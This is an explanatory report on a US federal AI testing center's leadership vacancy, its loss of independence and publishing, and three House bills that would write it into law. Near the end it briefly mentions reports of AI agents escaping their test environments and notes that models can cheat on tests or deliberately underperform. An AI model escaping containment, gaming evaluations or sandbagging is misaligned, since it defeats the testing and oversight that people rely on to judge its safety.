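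ABC News says the center "has experienced departures" but does not say how many people left, who they were or when they went. The two directors who left account for some of the departures. Without more detail, it is impossible to tell how much testing expertise the center lost under Raman. Even a few resignations could hurt, because a small office may have only one or two people who know how to run a particular kind of test.

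### Independence and influence

Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could politicize decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and particularly that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages a program on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such jobs.

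The center was never very independent. It belongs to a department run by a political appointee, and the June halt showed that White House officials could stop its reports without any change in the reporting line. The new danger is pressure earlier, while staff are still choosing tests or writing up results. The halt on publication makes this danger worse because it keeps developers and British testers from comparing the center's methods and scores with their own, which could reveal a softened conclusion.

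Political pressure could also make the findings too harsh. The same administration had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut down its models over a jailbreak that seems to have been minor. An official who disliked a company might want a frightening result about its latest model. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, so they could respond by giving the center less access, and the center would lose the trust that Budd had praised.

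Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is a good one. Politico named Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and two senior White House aides among the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos in the spring, according to Transformer. Testers who work alongside such people are more likely to be heard before a decision than testers who send a report up through NIST and Commerce.

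The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets the center's appropriation, and the administration had asked for a large increase for fiscal 2027 before any of these changes. White House support could help that request, but so could public reports showing Congress what it was paying for. OpenAI, one of the companies the center tests, was an influential ally outside the government and had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

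A closer link to the White House would probably do the center more good than harm if it could publish its findings again. If it couldn't, the center would still gain influence over decisions, but nobody outside the government could judge whether its advice was sound. As of early December, there was no public sign that the center had resumed regular reports.

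## The search for a permanent director

As of 5 December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have named a permanent director. The last dated report of the vacancy is an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November. The names of the people Raman considered are not public, and nobody has said publicly that they turned the job down.

Axios reported that on 20 July the department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Quartz repeated the forecast from Axios. The Associated Press story appeared 111 days later, and by 5 December the wait had reached 138 days. Raman has therefore run the center for longer than the last director, Fall, who was there for 88 days even counting from the first news of his selection.

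The forecast was probably sincere. The department had little to gain from promising a date it would visibly miss, and Raman had reportedly been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Either the search ran into problems after July or the administration stopped treating it as urgent.

### Who appoints the director

The commerce secretary appoints the center's director, without a presidential nomination or a Senate vote. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint officials below the top rank. Under the law that governs NIST, the secretary appoints all of the institute's officers and employees except the NIST director. This rule covers the center's director because the center is part of NIST and has no statute of its own.

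Commerce has filled the center's senior posts without Senate confirmation from the start. In one 2024 announcement, Raimondo added five people to the leadership team under Kelly, including a chief vision officer and a head of international engagement, according to NIST. In April 2026, Commerce replaced Burns with Fall within about a week. Raman's post at NIST does require Senate confirmation, which came 228 days after the Senate received his first nomination.

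Lutnick has less freedom to choose a director in practice than he has by law. The White House reportedly forced out his department's first choice, and Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A candidate would probably need the approval of all three men, and perhaps of Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar.

No federal deadline forces them to agree. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which governs temporary service in vacant posts, covers only jobs that the president fills with the Senate's consent. It does not apply to the center's directorship, so Lutnick can leave Raman there indefinitely. The law normally allows an acting official 210 days, or about 300 if the post is vacant when a new president takes office, as NIST's directorship was in January 2025. Even if the 210-day limit applied to Raman, it would not expire until mid-February 2027.

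### Why the job may be hard to fill

Neither Commerce nor the White House has explained the delay. The best-documented obstacle is the administration's suspicion of people from AI companies, or at least from Anthropic. Transformer describes Burns as highly respected and attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company.

Few people know how to test frontier models, and most of them have probably worked for a leading developer or an outside evaluator. By October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, so a recent job at any of the three could count against a candidate. A researcher from Google DeepMind or Microsoft might still have been acceptable.

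The job had also become less attractive. A new director would follow one who lasted four days and another who lasted three months, and would take over a center that had stopped publishing its research. The White House's plan to move three of the center's senior officials made it unclear how much control a director would have. Transformer suggests that a firmer legal footing might help the center attract talent. The same should apply to its director, whose job has been the least secure.

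A candidate for director also had reason to ask whether the center would stay in the Commerce Department. Two people told Transformer that some members of the House Science Committee had discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department. The members worried that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing products for safety. Transformer did not expect a move soon.

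The job also had attractions. Reuters reported in October that the center had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and Transformer had reported in July that this role might be "crucial". If these reports are right, a director could have real influence over which models the government worries about. But the framework is secret, so a candidate from outside the government could not easily check what the center's role involved.

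The evidence on pay is more general. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow argues that attracting leading AI researchers requires special hiring powers and competitive pay, and suggests retention bonuses. The memo covers staff as a whole and gives no example of a candidate who refused the directorship over money. Federal salaries are low by the standards of AI companies, but Burns accepted the job anyway, and an experienced government manager like Fall would not have had to give up an AI company's salary.

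The law lets NIST hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules, which offers a partial way around the pay problem. It is unclear whether Raman had any of those positions left, or whether Commerce would use one for a director.

Candidates' stock in AI companies is a plausible obstacle to filling the post, though no public report links the vacancy to a candidate's investments. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A director with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of tests of that company's models. Selling could be costly for someone who expected the shares to rise, and a director who could not deal with a leading developer would be of limited use.

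The delay was most likely because the administration was changing who controlled the center. While the White House was planning to move senior officials out of Commerce, it would have been premature to choose a director to work under Lutnick and Raman, and with Raman as acting head, nobody had to choose one. This is an inference from the timing, and it explains the delay in October better than the delay in August. A search may already have failed over the summer.

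### Three proposals in the House

In 2026, before Fall resigned, members of the House proposed three ways to write the center into law. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to make the center permanent, was involved in all three. The proposals differ considerably on who would lead it.

| Proposal | Director | Authorized funding | Expires after | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
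| American Leadership in AI Act | NIST's director or a designee | $10 million for fiscal 2027 | 6 years | Introduced 27 April |
| Great American AI Act | Appointed by the commerce secretary | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | 3 years | Discussion draft of 2 June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Appointed by the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | 5 years | Approved in committee 25 June |

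The funding figures are authorizations, which permit spending but do not provide the money. Congress would still have to appropriate it each year.

Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the first proposal four days after news broke that Fall would replace Burns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would make NIST's director "or appropriate designee" the head of the center. Raman's current double role would become the legal default, and the center would have no vacancy as long as NIST had a director. The guarantee would be limited, because NIST itself went without a confirmed director from January 2025 until June 2026.

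The bill would also extend NIST's special power to hire technical experts by two years. It went to seven House committees, which tends to slow a bill, and does not appear to have moved since.

Obernolte's House draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is much more ambitious. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint its director. Unlike the other two proposals, it does not put the center inside NIST. The director would license private organizations to audit frontier developers, review their audits, refer cases to the attorney general and charge fees to cover the costs. The present director only advises and tests, so the new job would be closer to a regulator's.

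The draft stalled over a provision to override state AI laws temporarily, not over money for the center. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the provision, which Transformer reports was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of the draft as separate bills.

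### The bill that got furthest

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has the best prospects of the three. Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June with Democrat Valerie Foushee and three other cosponsors, including Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee. The committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

The text Obernolte offered there, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), gives the secretary three months from enactment to appoint a director, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST. (It misstates Raman's title as under secretary for standards and "innovation" instead of "technology".) The director must have enough experience to provide advice and leadership, a requirement loose enough to admit Burns, Fall or Raman. The text includes no penalty for missing the deadline,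 so it would put pressure on Lutnick but would not guarantee an appointment.

The director's powers matter more than the deadline. Under the bill, the White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. Bullock expected only a slight improvement from the bill, but he was discussing its funding, and the bill goes further on influence. The center's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision in the Anthropic dispute in June. A guaranteed place in the process might have helped, or it might have made no difference, since much of the dispute was conducted through phone calls and personal access to the president.

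The director could also publish evaluations whenever the director "determines appropriate". This would make it harder for White House officials to justify an order like the one in June that stopped the center's reports. But a director who can be fired at any time would hesitate to defy such an order. The center would still need a company's consent to release information the company had supplied.

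Obernolte called the $20 million in his bill "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That amount is double the center's 2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. He offered one amendment to raise the funding to $100 million and another to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts, then withdrew both. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the center needed. Babin also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it later.

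Transformer attributes the retreat to House rules, which keep a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the center was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped the funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Obernolte's amendment got further than that, since the House Science Committee lists it as withdrawn, but the rule probably explains why he withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, also withdrew an amendment on appropriations and loan repayment, perhaps with the center's $10 million technology loan in mind.

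The committee adopted amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and tracking AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Each amendment makes sense, but together they give a small center more work without more money or experts.

The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the committee's approval as the latest action. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The committee's unanimous vote would be a good argument for doing so.

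In July Bullock told Transformer that Congress might do nothing for a while and then rush to strengthen the center after a frightening incident. Reports of AI agents escaping their test environments followed that summer. Trump responded with a voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force, and Congress did not pass the bill.

### What kind of director the center needs

The case for a technical expert is that the director has to decide which tests to run and whether to believe the results. A model can cheat on a test or perform below its ability, and a director who has built such systems is more likely to notice. An expert would also find it easier to recruit other experts and to argue with developers about their own products. But the center already has technical leaders, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. A director without a technical background could rely on them if they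 stay.

A government manager should be better at getting other agencies to listen, but Fall's experience counts against the idea that knowing the government is enough. He had about as good a résumé for this as the administration could have found, and the center still lost ground while he ran it. The president listened to the people who made the decisions in June, but apparently not to Fall. His three months were too short for a fair trial, though, and the June executive order would have been hard for anyone to stop.

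Britain's AI Security Institute combines technical expertise with political access. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, the institute got an interim director in September 2025 who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute has still had more influence than the American center, so temporary leadership does not by itself make a testing body weak. The American center would do best with a technical expert whom the White House already trusts. Few people fit that description, and the administration ruled some of them out by treating a job at Anthropic as a disqualification.

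In the memo, the policy fellow proposes solving the problem of access by law. The director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. This would be a lot of authority for the head of a small office, and a president could still ignore unwanted advice.

A Senate-confirmed director would have more standing, and senators could question the nominee in public about matters such as publishing test results. But if confirmation took as long as Raman's did, someone nominated the day Fall resigned would not have taken office until spring 2027. Requiring confirmation would also bring the post under the Vacancies Act, but that law lets an acting official continue while a nomination is pending, so it would not prevent a long vacancy.

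Raman, the center's head since July, is Senate-confirmed, but for a different job. Senators asked him about the center in the spring and got cautious answers, and his rank has not visibly protected its work. He can give the center only part of his time, so he is an imperfect comparison for a director confirmed to the post. Confirmation also would not have protected Burns from dismissal, since a president can generally dismiss Senate-confirmed officials at will. None of the three House proposals would give the center's director a fixed term or limit the grounds for dismissal.
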